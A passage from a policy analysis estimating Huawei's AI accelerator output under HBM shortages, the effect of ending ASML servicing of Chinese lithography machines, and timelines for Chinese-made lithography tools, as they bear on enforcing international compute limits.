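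The stockpile also became outdated, because it was mostly HBM2E, in stacks too small and slow for the HBM version of Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950DT. Epoch AI therefore assumes that Huawei has kept making the older 910C to use up the stockpile.

### Epoch AI's production model

Epoch AI's model, published in September 2026, calculates how many accelerators each source of memory can support and converts them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The table gives the model's median estimates for 2026. The last column is approximate and is derived from Epoch AI's total and its rating of the Ascend 950 at about half an H100.

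| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year, so Huawei's output will be under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's range. Only about a seventh of Huawei's computing power will come from chips with Chinese HBM.

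For later years, Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It takes its wafer numbers from SemiAnalysis. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate that CXMT put about 5,000 wafers a month into HBM at the end of 2025. They expect 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip, which together cut its 2026 estimate by three quarters. It also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. XMC, a smaller manufacturer in Wuhan, adds a tenth as much as CXMT makes, all of it for Huawei.

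On these assumptions, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, but Huawei's weaker processors would account for much more of the gap by then. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of about 200 times. In 2028, the memory gap falls to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times.

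A compute limit would cap an absolute amount of compute, though, not a share of Nvidia's output. One per cent of Nvidia's 2028 output is about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Huawei will make in 2026 using memory from all sources. Chinese HBM production could therefore remain far behind and still support enough chips to exceed a cap.

Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 assumes that Chinese factories will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, though some analysts expect only 1.4 million. It also assumes that 30% of the wafers will be for HBM, which is 18 times the HBM wafer capacity at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18% of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028, but about 14 to 20 times Huawei's total for 2026.

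Epoch AI calls the 2030 case a rough scenario, partly because it had to guess the specifications of a chip that Huawei has not yet described. Its forecasts to 2028 are firmer but still uncertain. They assume that memory remains the scarcest part, so they would be too high if logic dies or packaging ran short. The size of the gap also depends on the measure used. Huawei's 2028 output on Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's when measured by how fast the chips can move data instead of how fast they calculate. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges for computing power, Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times Huawei's.

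Other estimates for 2026 are higher. Grunewald and Akula expected Chinese manufacturers to produce about 7 million HBM "dies", enough for roughly 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. That figure works only if they meant stacks. At eight stacks a chip, with 70% of the packages working, 7 million stacks would make 612,500 chips. Seven million single dies, at eight to a stack, would make only about 77,000.

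Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips, at four stacks each, implies just under 1 million working stacks for Huawei alone. Patel and colleagues had forecast about 2 million for the whole country. Timing could explain much of the disagreement, because Epoch AI's estimate would be 960,000 chips without its two adjustments. The lower estimates now look more plausible, because Downing reported in late November that there was no volume production, which would be surprising if CXMT had made anywhere near 7 million stacks.

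### CXMT's progress and Huawei's own brand

CXMT had planned to be further along by now. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that in October 2025 the company had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned large-scale production for 2026. CXMT has since moved on to HBM3E, and The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that it had begun making small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described this as risk production, an early run before the process is fully proven, with mass production possible in 2027.

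On 28 October 2026, Reuters gave the most detailed account of CXMT's HBM3E plans, citing two unnamed people familiar with them. CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, although only 20 to 30% of its HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E, and one of the sources expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT is going ahead because Chinese chip designers can't get enough memory elsewhere.

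Past forecasts also give reason to expect delays. In August 2025 Patel, Xie and Bennett expected CXMT's capacity for making through-silicon vias to match Micron's by the end of the year. Ten months later Wang and colleagues, writing for the same firm, found that only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 monthly wafers had been going into HBM at the end of 2025. CXMT may have had unused equipment, since a worldwide shortage has made ordinary memory more profitable than HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push the company towards HBM anyway. CXMT would then have a lot of room to expand HBM production, because even 30,000 wafers a month would be less than a tenth of its capacity at the end of 2026.

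Huawei puts its own brand names on the memory in its accelerators, which can make its memory supply look more independent than it is. In September 2025 it announced two kinds for the Ascend 950 series. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026), a report for a Chinese business newspaper, describes HiBL 1.0 as the cheaper one, for processing prompts and recommendation systems. The faster HiZQ 2.0 is for training models and generating answers. Huawei designed both but has not said who manufactures them.

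HiBL is the slower memory in the 950PR, so it is probably not HBM. The 950DT's HiZQ memory could come from CXMT, XMC or smugglers. Patel, Xie and Bennett identified XMC and a packaging company, SJSemi, as Huawei's HBM partners, but said the work was only at research scale in 2025. Huawei and XMC had denied such a partnership the year before, according to South China Morning Post's *Huawei, chip maker Wuhan Xinxin develop high-bandwidth memory chips amid US restrictions*. it-daily's *China’s Memory Manufacturing Push* describes another possible source, a large memory factory that Huawei, the memory company SwaySure and the city of Shenzhen are reportedly building. No one has independently confirmed the plan.

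Huawei will present a more ambitious design at an engineering conference in February 2027. According to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), the design has twice the data-pin density of the chips the two Korean companies now mass-produce. It bonds five whole wafers together, copper to copper, without solder bumps. This allows far more connections, but the manufacturer can't remove bad dies before stacking. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59% of the five-layer stacks would, even with perfect bonding. 王 notes that it is unclear whether the design is related to the memory planned for Ascend chips. A conference paper also gives little evidence of when a factory could produce the design in volume.

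### Slower memory and smuggling

Half of Huawei's 2026 accelerators are 950PRs, which avoid the shortage by using slower memory. The 950PR has the same logic dies as the 950DT and does arithmetic at the same speed, but it could be as little as 40% as fast when a model generates an answer, because the chip must then repeatedly read the model's weights from memory. Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for running leading models on a large scale and for training them by reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time generating answers.

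Chinese companies' behaviour supports that judgement. They wouldn't pay $4,000 for a unit of smuggled HBM, or start a production line that has to discard most of its output, if the memory CXMT already makes in quantity were good enough. Huawei's published plans through 2029 show no sign of a wider move to slower memory. But Epoch AI warns that such plans can change in a severe shortage, and that new ways of designing or running models could reduce the need for fast memory.

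Whether the 950PR weakens the leverage of HBM depends on how an agreement defines computing power. If the agreement capped only arithmetic speed, a 950PR would count the same as a 950DT, and Huawei could replace lost 950DTs with 950PRs and add as much computing power as before, provided that CXMT supplied the slower memory. The 950PRs would add less computing power than the 950DTs they replaced if the definition also counted memory speed.

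Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI inferred the volume from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. If the $4,000 unit in Stan's report is a single stack of 24 to 36 GB, the street price is now 7 to 11 times what Epoch AI assumed. The distributors may have charged much less than a street broker, but if they charged more than $15 per gigabyte, the same revenue would mean fewer chips than Epoch AI estimated. Stan also quotes a criticism of the original report, which relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no shipment volumes or seizures.

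The price of smuggled HBM limits how much it can help a commercial buyer. Four stacks at $4,000 each would cost $16,000, and Epoch AI assumes a price of only about $20,000 for a finished 950DT. A government trying to exceed a compute limit quickly might pay anyway. Epoch AI tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply to it. This would cost over $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, but much less would be enough to shorten the leverage window.

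### The machines behind Chinese memory

The upstream view, that each replacement depends on something foreign further up the supply chain, fits CXMT quite well. The company makes its memory with lithography machines from ASML and etching and deposition equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, and those machines need servicing.

How much this reliance could slow CXMT depends on the manufacturing step. Zakaria finds few hard barriers in etching, deposition or through-silicon vias, because Chinese toolmakers already sell machines with suitable specifications, and none in bonding equipment, which US controls didn't cover as of late 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that three Chinese companies are developing machines to assemble HBM. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues think the vias matter more. They say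 that CXMT can still buy the best via-making equipment from Japan, and that well-targeted controls could greatly slow its conversion from ordinary memory to HBM.

Zakaria is optimistic partly because of advertised specifications, but acknowledges that these may be exaggerated. Zakaria also estimates that China meets only about 15% of its needs in advanced etching and 5 to 10% in deposition. A Chinese machine that works in a demonstration may still be too slow or unreliable for a factory making tens of thousands of wafers a month, so tighter Japanese controls could well matter more than Zakaria suggests.

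Even SK Hynix, the market leader, has been vulnerable to a single toolmaker. In April 2025 the Korean company Hanmi, angry that SK Hynix had bought bonding machines from a competitor, withdrew its service staff from SK Hynix's factories. In their study of HBM, Patel and colleagues judged that without them, SK Hynix would have become unable to ship its main products within months, if not weeks. SK Hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the service staff returned.

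Lithography sets a more distant limit. CXMT's current DRAM process is good enough for HBM3, and Zakaria expects multipatterning to take it two generations further without EUV machines. That would be enough for HBM4, but probably a slower version. The best HBM4 has a base die made on an advanced logic process that CXMT can't easily obtain. For HBM4E, the next generation, both the DRAM and the base die would be difficult to make. Unless China gets EUV machines, from abroad or from its own toolmakers, its accelerators could have inferior memory well after the shortage ends.

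CXMT's stockpile of machines may last into 2027, so new controls on equipment would probably have little effect on HBM supply that year. They would mainly threaten later growth, from 55,000 wafers a month to 100,000 and beyond, and the move to newer generations of HBM.

### When the window closes

The period of leverage began in the second half of 2026, as the memory stockpile ran down. Without the stockpiled memory, and with everything else at its 2026 level, Huawei's annual output in H100-equivalents would fall by about 39% overall and by about 68% for chips with HBM.

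The window's closing date depends on what counts as adequate supply. The lowest standard is enough Chinese HBM to match all the HBM Huawei used in 2026. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's chips for that year contain about 86 million GB of HBM, 23 million of it Chinese, so Chinese supply has to grow to about 3.7 times its 2026 level. CXMT's forecast wafer rate for the end of 2026 is about four times the average rate that produced its deliveries that year. Those wafers would become finished chips around May 2027, closing the window by the middle of the year. That date looks too early, because CXMT's yields are poor and it was not producing in volume in late November. If the expansion runs a year late, the window closes in mid-2028.

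A higher standard is enough HBM for all the logic dies that Chinese factories could make. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough memory. Those chips would need about 640 million GB of HBM, or 28 times the Chinese supply to Huawei in 2026. At the rate of expansion that Epoch AI considers reasonable for CXMT, Chinese manufacturers would reach that output in about 2029 or 2030, or later if the allies restrict the machines.

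Once the lower standard is met, withholding HBM can no longer push Huawei's production below its 2026 level. Until the higher standard is met, withholding HBM can still slow how quickly China adds computing power beyond a cap. From the second half of 2026, withholding HBM could therefore help enforce a compute limit by cutting production until some time between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and by slowing growth until about 2030.

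## Servicing and spare parts for lithography machines already in China

A company cut off from HBM can estimate when it will run short, because each accelerator it makes uses some up. A lithography machine can print wafers for many years, and banning new sales has no effect on the machines China already has. Foreign governments can disrupt those only by ending the servicing that keeps them accurate, as the MATCH Act would require for ASML's immersion machines. Experts disagree about whether Chinese fabs would then lose the use of the machines within a year or keep them running more or less indefinitely.

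### What keeps an immersion machine running

A fab prints dozens of layers on each wafer, and each layer has to line up with the ones below it. Heat, vibration and wear worsen this alignment, called overlay, so engineers regularly measure and recalibrate the machine. Even a slight drift reduces the yield, according to *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. The laser, the lenses and the stage that carries the wafer also need new parts at set intervals, and the software needs updating as the fab adjusts its process.

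The laser wears out in a fairly predictable way. It makes 193 nm light by passing high-voltage discharges through a gas containing argon and fluorine. The discharges erode the electrodes and contaminate the gas, so engineers refresh the gas regularly and eventually replace the whole chamber. Wear depends mainly on how many pulses the laser has fired, so multipatterning uses up lasers faster, and a fab can make a laser last longer by printing less.

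ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs for preventive maintenance, calibration and part replacement. A fab's own staff can handle much of the daily upkeep, but 虎嗅网 reports that they still rely heavily on the maker to calibrate the core modules, trace complicated faults and repair or replace major components.

ChinaTalk expects that if ASML leaves, the fabs will hire its local engineers, some of whom work for subcontractors, at higher pay. However, ASML sends specialists from the Netherlands and elsewhere for particular jobs. The local engineers would bring their skills but not ASML's software updates, parts supply or access to machine data. According to *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), whose pseudonymous author claims 30 years in lithography, the machines produce data that even the fabs running them can't see.

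### The machines China has

*China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reported in October that Chinese fabs had bought about 343 ASML immersion machines by early 2026. According to 虎嗅网, about 270 of these are NXT:1980i machines, 28 are the newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, and about 45 are the NXT:1970i or older. Shilov's article describes the NXT:1980i as able to produce 7 nm processors. The total is an estimate of cumulative imports, so some of the machines may no longer work. @lithos_graphein puts the number in operation at about 350, which may be the same estimate rounded up.

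China has few of the newest models partly because the Dutch government withdrew permission for some shipments, as ASML announced in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). The Netherlands has required a licence to export the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i since September 2024, but it has not banned their export.

Much of the fleet is quite new. According to McGuire, China bought 90 immersion machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Those 90 were 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold that year and make up more than a quarter of the estimated fleet. McGuire took the figures from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP on its investigation of the five largest toolmakers.

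Larger numbers in the press usually include other kinds of equipment. DigiTimes counted 93 lithography machines of all types imported from the Netherlands in 2021, 78 in 2022 and 176 in 2023. McGuire's figures imply that only about a fifth of the 2021 and 2022 imports were immersion models. ASML's China manager once gave a total of about 1,400 in an interview, but that included both lithography and measuring machines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* corrected its headline figure, which came from a mistranslation of the same interview.

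Not all of the 343 machines print AI chips, since memory makers and fabs for older logic chips also use them. In an emergency, the Chinese government could reserve parts for the fabs that matter most. It couldn't quickly replace the fleet, because Chinese toolmakers expected to deliver only about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 (James 2026, *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*).

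### Rival forecasts

The one-year forecast, from unnamed experts cited by ChinaTalk, is the most pessimistic for China. In 2024, *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* (Tom's Hardware) similarly warned that machines might stop working by 2025. The Dutch government was reportedly about to let ASML's service licences lapse at the end of 2024 (see also van Gerven, 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*). But the servicing continued, so the warning was never tested.

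McGuire says in one passage of the testimony that without ASML's servicing, China "likely could not continue to operate" its DUV machines. Later, McGuire says only that restrictions on servicing would probably degrade China's advanced production. The second claim is easier to defend, because a machine that has lost some accuracy can still print chips.

Sterling (2024), reporting for Reuters, quoted Paul Triolo, an American expert on Chinese technology, whose forecast was closer to the second version. Triolo described a decline over weeks or months. The machines would run less well without software updates, but Chinese engineers already know how to operate them. Sterling added that nobody had tried to run an advanced ASML machine without the company's help.

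ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects much less disruption. He told an audience in November that if ASML left its Chinese customers' fabs, someone else would immediately start servicing the machines under another brand, according to *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026). He said this had already happened with other toolmakers' equipment, and that those fabs were still running.

| Source | Expected result of ending service | Main reason |
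|---|---|---|
| Experts cited by ChinaTalk | All machines inoperable within a year | Fabs need the makers' engineers and parts |
| McGuire | Machines probably can't keep operating, or production degrades | Dependence on ASML |
| Triolo, in Sterling | Decline over weeks or months | No software updates, and no substitutes for some parts |
| ChinaTalk's author | Fabs keep running, though lithography is at risk | Engineers are local, but parts are harder to replace |
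| 虎嗅网 | Some machines keep running while problems gradually build up | Fabs have some skills and spares of their own |
| Fouquet, in 王 | Fabs keep running | Other companies take over the servicing |

McGuire and Fouquet both have an interest in the answer. McGuire wants allied governments to end servicing, and his case is stronger if the effect would be large. Fouquet wants ASML to keep selling servicing. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML earned about €3.3 billion, or 28% of its revenue, from machines already installed around the world. These interests don't make either man's forecast wrong, but neither offers measurements of how a machine performs without its maker's support.

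The forecasts also differ in what they count as failure. Fouquet addresses whether fabs keep running, and Triolo addresses how well the machines work. Both could be right if Chinese fabs kept all their machines running but got fewer good chips from them. The one-year forecast is harder to reconcile with the others, and it depends mostly on the supply of parts.

### Where the parts would come from

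One ChinaTalk article describes part replacement as constant, because gases run out and components break. Another, *Lithography*, says that immersion machines often run for months without maintenance and for much longer before needing a spare part. Both can be true of a large fleet. If each of 343 machines needed one new part a year, Chinese fabs would still use almost one a day.

The machines would all stop within a year only if each needed a part that China could not buy, make or take from storage in that time. The reliability described in *Lithography* makes that unlikely. But the machines became known for reliability while ASML was servicing them, and they may break down more often when someone else calibrates them.

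Chinese fabs don't publish how many spares they hold. They have had reasons to stock up since at least 2024, when a Dutch plan to end servicing became public. The MATCH Act would give them more time to do so, because it allows allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls before the US acts alone. A rush like the one before the HBM ban is less likely, because lithography parts are more specialised than HBM and ASML could refuse large orders. Fabs could still add to their stocks during that period.

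ASML has also been moving repair work closer to its Chinese customers. TrendForce's *ASML Moves Ahead with New Beijing Repair Hub in 2025* (2025) reported plans for a centre in Beijing to repair and reuse parts, which would cut shipping times and the cost of spares. If ASML later had to leave, experienced repair staff, and perhaps some equipment and parts, would remain in China.

A market in unofficial parts already exists. According to a Financial Times investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers have been fitting older immersion machines with better wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems. Some parts came from machines taken apart outside China, and others from suppliers in legal grey zones. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists,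 installed and calibrated them. ASML is allowed to do basic maintenance on these machines but not major upgrades, so the fabs had found a way to get some of the most demanding work done without ASML.

This is the best evidence that Chinese fabs could cope with a cut-off, but ASML still provided basic support for the upgraded machines. The fabs could also choose which machines to upgrade and when. After a cut-off, they would have to repair whatever broke, and dozens of machines might need the same scarce part.

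If a ban covered only advanced fabs, a fab making older chips could still order spare parts and pass them on to an advanced one. According to *Lithography*, most spare parts fit both the restricted and the unrestricted models. To prevent this, ASML would have to know where each part went. A ban covering the whole country would avoid the problem but cut off many fabs that have nothing to do with AI.

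Lasers and lenses are the hardest parts to replace. Two companies supply the lasers, ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese firm Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk says the MATCH Act is unclear on whether these companies could keep delivering lasers after ASML's engineers left, and expects the US government to enforce only the minimum. If deliveries continued, a servicing ban would be much less effective. The article also names a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, as a possible substitute, but gives no figures for the power, stability or lifetime of its lasers. In 2024 Sterling reported that there were no known alternatives to the specialised lasers and lenses. The lenses, supplied by the German company Zeiss, wear more slowly than the lasers, so a shortage of them would probably take longer to matter.

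Fabs could also keep some machines running by taking parts from others, as Russian airlines have done with Western aircraft. Sterling notes that most of the machines ASML has ever made are still in service. This suggests they are durable, but it also means that few scrapped machines are available, so many of the machines used for parts would have to come from China's own fleet.

### What happened after October 2022

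American toolmakers withdrew from advanced Chinese fabs once before, under the October 2022 rules. The withdrawal affected machines for etching, deposition and measurement, because no American company makes lithography machines for these fabs.

The clearest public evidence on the effect of losing servicing comes from SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm production line. McGuire describes the fab as completely cut off from US technology, yet reports that fabs like it have kept operating, expanded and improved their yields. McGuire credits this partly to Dutch and Japanese machines and servicing. Any American machines still in use at SMIC South had gone three years without official support by the time of McGuire's account. Fouquet may have had machines like these in mind.

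Less is known about YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory. American companies had to stop servicing its advanced production too, but McGuire does not say which machines failed or how much output YMTC lost. From 2022 to 2024, YMTC was one of the thirty largest customers of every major toolmaker. This suggests it kept investing, although some of those purchases came before the American companies withdrew.

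Allied firms gained a lot of business from the controls. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese organisations that American firms could not sell to, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50%. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that toolmakers outside the United States sold only slightly less to restricted organisations in early 2025.

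American companies also kept losing service revenue after 2022. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reported that Applied Materials had stopped maintaining equipment for some Chinese customers, which reduced its revenue by $400 million in its 2025 financial year.

The episode is evidence against the claim that advanced fabs stop soon after a toolmaker leaves, but it is weaker evidence about lithography. A fab that loses an American etching machine can often buy a Japanese or Chinese one, and ASML's engineers were still there to keep the lithography accurate. If ASML left, fabs would have no comparable replacement, because Nikon, the other maker of immersion machines, is Japanese and would presumably have to obey the same ban.

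### Remote disabling and machine data

A machine that loses service keeps working until something wears out or drifts too far out of calibration. If ASML could disable the machines in China with a remote command, the onset delay would be close to zero, and stocks of spare parts wouldn't help.

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML could remotely shut off the EUV machines at TSMC in Taiwan if China invaded. China has no ASML EUV machines, and the report doesn't establish that the older immersion machines it does have can be shut off the same way. If they can, a Chinese fab that expected a shutdown could try to disconnect them from outside networks first, but it would then lose remote diagnostics.

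Fouquet has warned that ASML would lose "control" of the machines if it stopped servicing them. In context, he meant that servicing lets ASML know what condition the machines are in, not that ASML has a hidden switch. *Lithography* similarly says that ASML accounts for every machine, and that no Chinese company could run the newly restricted ones in secret. Such information could help inspectors check how heavily a fab was using its machines under a compute limit, but ASML would lose much of its access to that information if it stopped servicing them.

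@lithos_graphein argues that a ban would do more damage than that. The Chinese toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna could take over the servicing, copy ASML's machines part by part and collect the data that ASML uses to improve them. On this view, the ban would give China the means to build competitive lithography machines, which it could not otherwise do for a long time. Fouquet makes the milder point that once Chinese companies had learned to service the machines, they would keep that ability even if the policy later changed.

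CNAS expects a servicing ban to set Chinese engineers back, because they would no longer learn from ASML's staff. But they would also be freer to open the machines and study them. Which effect matters more depends on how useful the data hidden in the machines is, and outsiders have little evidence about that. The risk that Chinese engineers learn from dismantling the machines is greatest if foreign governments withdraw service early. If governments threatened to withdraw it only after a breach of the compute limits, Chinese companies would have less reason to take the machines apart in the meantime, although they might still prepare in secret.

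### Why output would probably fall gradually

Poor calibration reduces the number of good chips before it stops any machine. Suppose longer repairs mean a fab prints 20% fewer wafers, and worse overlay ruins an extra 1% of chips at each of 30 critical layers. The number of good chips per wafer would fall by 26%, because 0.99³⁰ is about 0.74. The fab's total output of good chips would fall by 41%, even though every machine was still running. Advanced chips would suffer most, because multipatterning leaves less room for error and requires more exposures.

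Machines would also stop at different times, because their parts differ in age. In an invented example, each of the 343 machines depends on one module that nobody in China can replace. The modules wear only in use, their ages are spread evenly from new to nearly worn out, and there are no spares. If a module lasts two years and fabs use every machine, about 14 machines stop each month, and half the fleet has stopped after a year.

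The government could instead keep 100 machines running for advanced chips and idle the other 243 to use their modules as spares. The average module has a year of life left, so the modules from all 343 machines could keep the 100 running for about 3.4 years. Fifty new spares would add another year.

| Invented module life | Time until half of all 343 machines stop | Time for which 100 machines could run on the whole fleet's modules |
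|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 1.7 years |
| 2 years | 12 months | 3.4 years |
| 3 years | 18 months | 5.1 years |

The longer times require fabs making memory and older chips to lose their machines immediately. The example could also overstate how long the fleet would last, because it assumes that engineers can move modules between machines without damaging them or losing accuracy, and it leaves out other parts that might fail first. However, it also ignores smuggling, repairs and Chinese-made replacements, which would make the fleet last longer.

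After a complete cut-off that included lasers and other parts, yield could plausibly start to slip within a few months, and China's output of advanced chips could halve in one to five years. The lower end of that range is close to the forecast of ChinaTalk's unnamed experts, and the upper end comes from the invented example. No published data on part lifetimes or Chinese stocks of spares support either figure, so the true time could be outside the range. If only ASML's engineers left and parts kept arriving, output might never halve.

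A state that broke a compute limit could therefore expect at least several months of nearly normal production, and perhaps years, after losing access to servicing and spare parts. The period of leverage would be even shorter if Chinese companies learned to make adequate lasers and optics before the old ones wore out.

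## Chinese lithography machines and the parts and materials they need

Repairs can keep China's ASML machines running longer, but only Chinese-made replacements can end China's dependence on those machines. A Chinese toolmaker has to build a working prototype, deliver a machine to a fab, get it working reliably there, and then make enough machines to replace the fleet. Many years can pass between these steps. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV came in 2019, according to *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, a December 2025 Reuters investigation by Potkin. SMEE, China's leading lithography company for two decades, built a prototype of a 90 nm machine in 2011 and has sold hardly any since, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

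### Immersion machines from Shanghai

The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna was established in August 2023 and has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital from two state-owned shareholders. It has taken on engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a startup affiliated with a Huawei-backed toolmaker.

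ASML expected to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Aishengna's planned output of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 would thus equal about 4% and 12% of ASML's.

Reports differ on whether fabs have received any of the machines. On 29 July The Straits Times wrote that SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to get the first ones later in the year. The next day, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered five and that fabs were testing them. Some of those could be earlier prototypes. Yuliangsheng had reportedly sent three machines to fabs by November 2025, although TrendForce traced that claim to a YouTube channel. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng was aiming for 12 DUV machines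 by the end of the year, according to Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*. That number may include non-immersion machines.

None of these reports describes a machine that has qualified for production. To qualify, a machine must prove accurate, fast and reliable enough on a fab's own wafers, which can take months. Aishengna has published no figures for speed or accuracy, whereas ASML's best immersion machine prints 330 wafers an hour and aligns layers to within 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's design to ASML's NXT:1950i, a machine from the late 2000s.

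Chinese fabs used to avoid domestic lithography machines. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on. But SMIC has been testing Yuliangsheng's machine since September 2025, and since the end of that year the Chinese government has required chipmakers adding capacity to get at least half of the equipment for it from Chinese suppliers. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huawei is also investing in lithography suppliers and helping them place their machines in fabs. In this case the evidence favours the view that denying China foreign equipment leads it to replace that equipment sooner.

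### How long it would take to replace the fleet

The table assumes that Aishengna meets its 2026 and 2027 targets. It shows when China would have 343 domestic machines, the estimated size of its ASML immersion fleet, and when it would have 100, the number reserved for advanced chips in the previous section's example.

| Yearly output after 2027 | 100 machines | 343 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20 | 2031 | 2043 |
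| Rises by 20 each year | 2029 | 2032 |
| Doubles each year | 2029 | 2031 |

Doubling output every year looks implausible, because Aishengna would have to build 320 machines in 2031. ASML, with its long-established suppliers, may reach about 220 in 2028. The table also assumes that a Chinese machine can print as many wafers as an ASML machine. If it printed half as many, China would need twice as many machines. With annual output rising by 20 machines each year, China would have enough for advanced chips in 2030 and enough to replace the whole fleet in 2034.

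Chinese machines could weaken foreign leverage before they can print the critical layers of advanced chips. Fabs use immersion machines for many older chips and for the less demanding layers of new ones. If Chinese machines took over some of that work, fabs could use the freed ASML machines to make AI accelerators or strip them for spare parts. A ban on servicing ASML machines would then do less damage.

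### Forecasts for immersion DUV

In June 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published the most detailed public forecast of Chinese lithography. Under its definition, China reaches a milestone only when domestic machines enter large-scale commercial use. The immersion DUV machines must be able to make 7 nm chips, and the EUV machines must be able to make 5 nm chips.

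The AI Futures Project uses the history of ASML and its customers in two ways, one of which is to compare whole industries. TSMC began commercial 7 nm production with immersion DUV in 2018, 30 years after the first DUV machine for research appeared. SMEE started in 2002, so the same interval would put the equivalent Chinese milestone in 2032. Counting from the first DUV machine sold gives a later date. ASML shipped its first in 1991, 27 years before TSMC's 7 nm production, and SMEE sold its first in 2011, which gives 2038.

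The other method is to compare machines. The AI Futures Project judges that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was similar to ASML's machines of 2007. From 2007, ASML took 8 years to release a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC took 11 years to begin commercial production with one. At the same pace, China would have such a machine in 2033 and begin commercial production with it in 2036.

| Large-scale commercial use | Comparing industries | Comparing machines |
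|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV capable of 7 nm | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV capable of 5 nm | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

Both methods assume that China will take as long as ASML and its customers did to make the same progress, so if Chinese machines were 18 years behind in 2025, they stay 18 years behind. The ranges show how much the answer depends on the choice of starting point, and they are not confidence intervals.

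The AI Futures Project treats these dates as a baseline to adjust but doesn't settle on a final figure. China could go faster because it knows which approaches worked. For example, ASML tried xenon as the source of EUV light before switching to tin, and Chinese engineers can start with tin. They can also take ASML machines apart, and their suppliers have state funding that doesn't depend on early profits. AI could help write control software faster and reduce the number of physical experiments, but the AI Futures Project is very uncertain about the size of this effect. China could also be slower, because its suppliers have less experience than ASML's had and its fabs may be worse at telling whether a fault comes from the lithography machine or another step.

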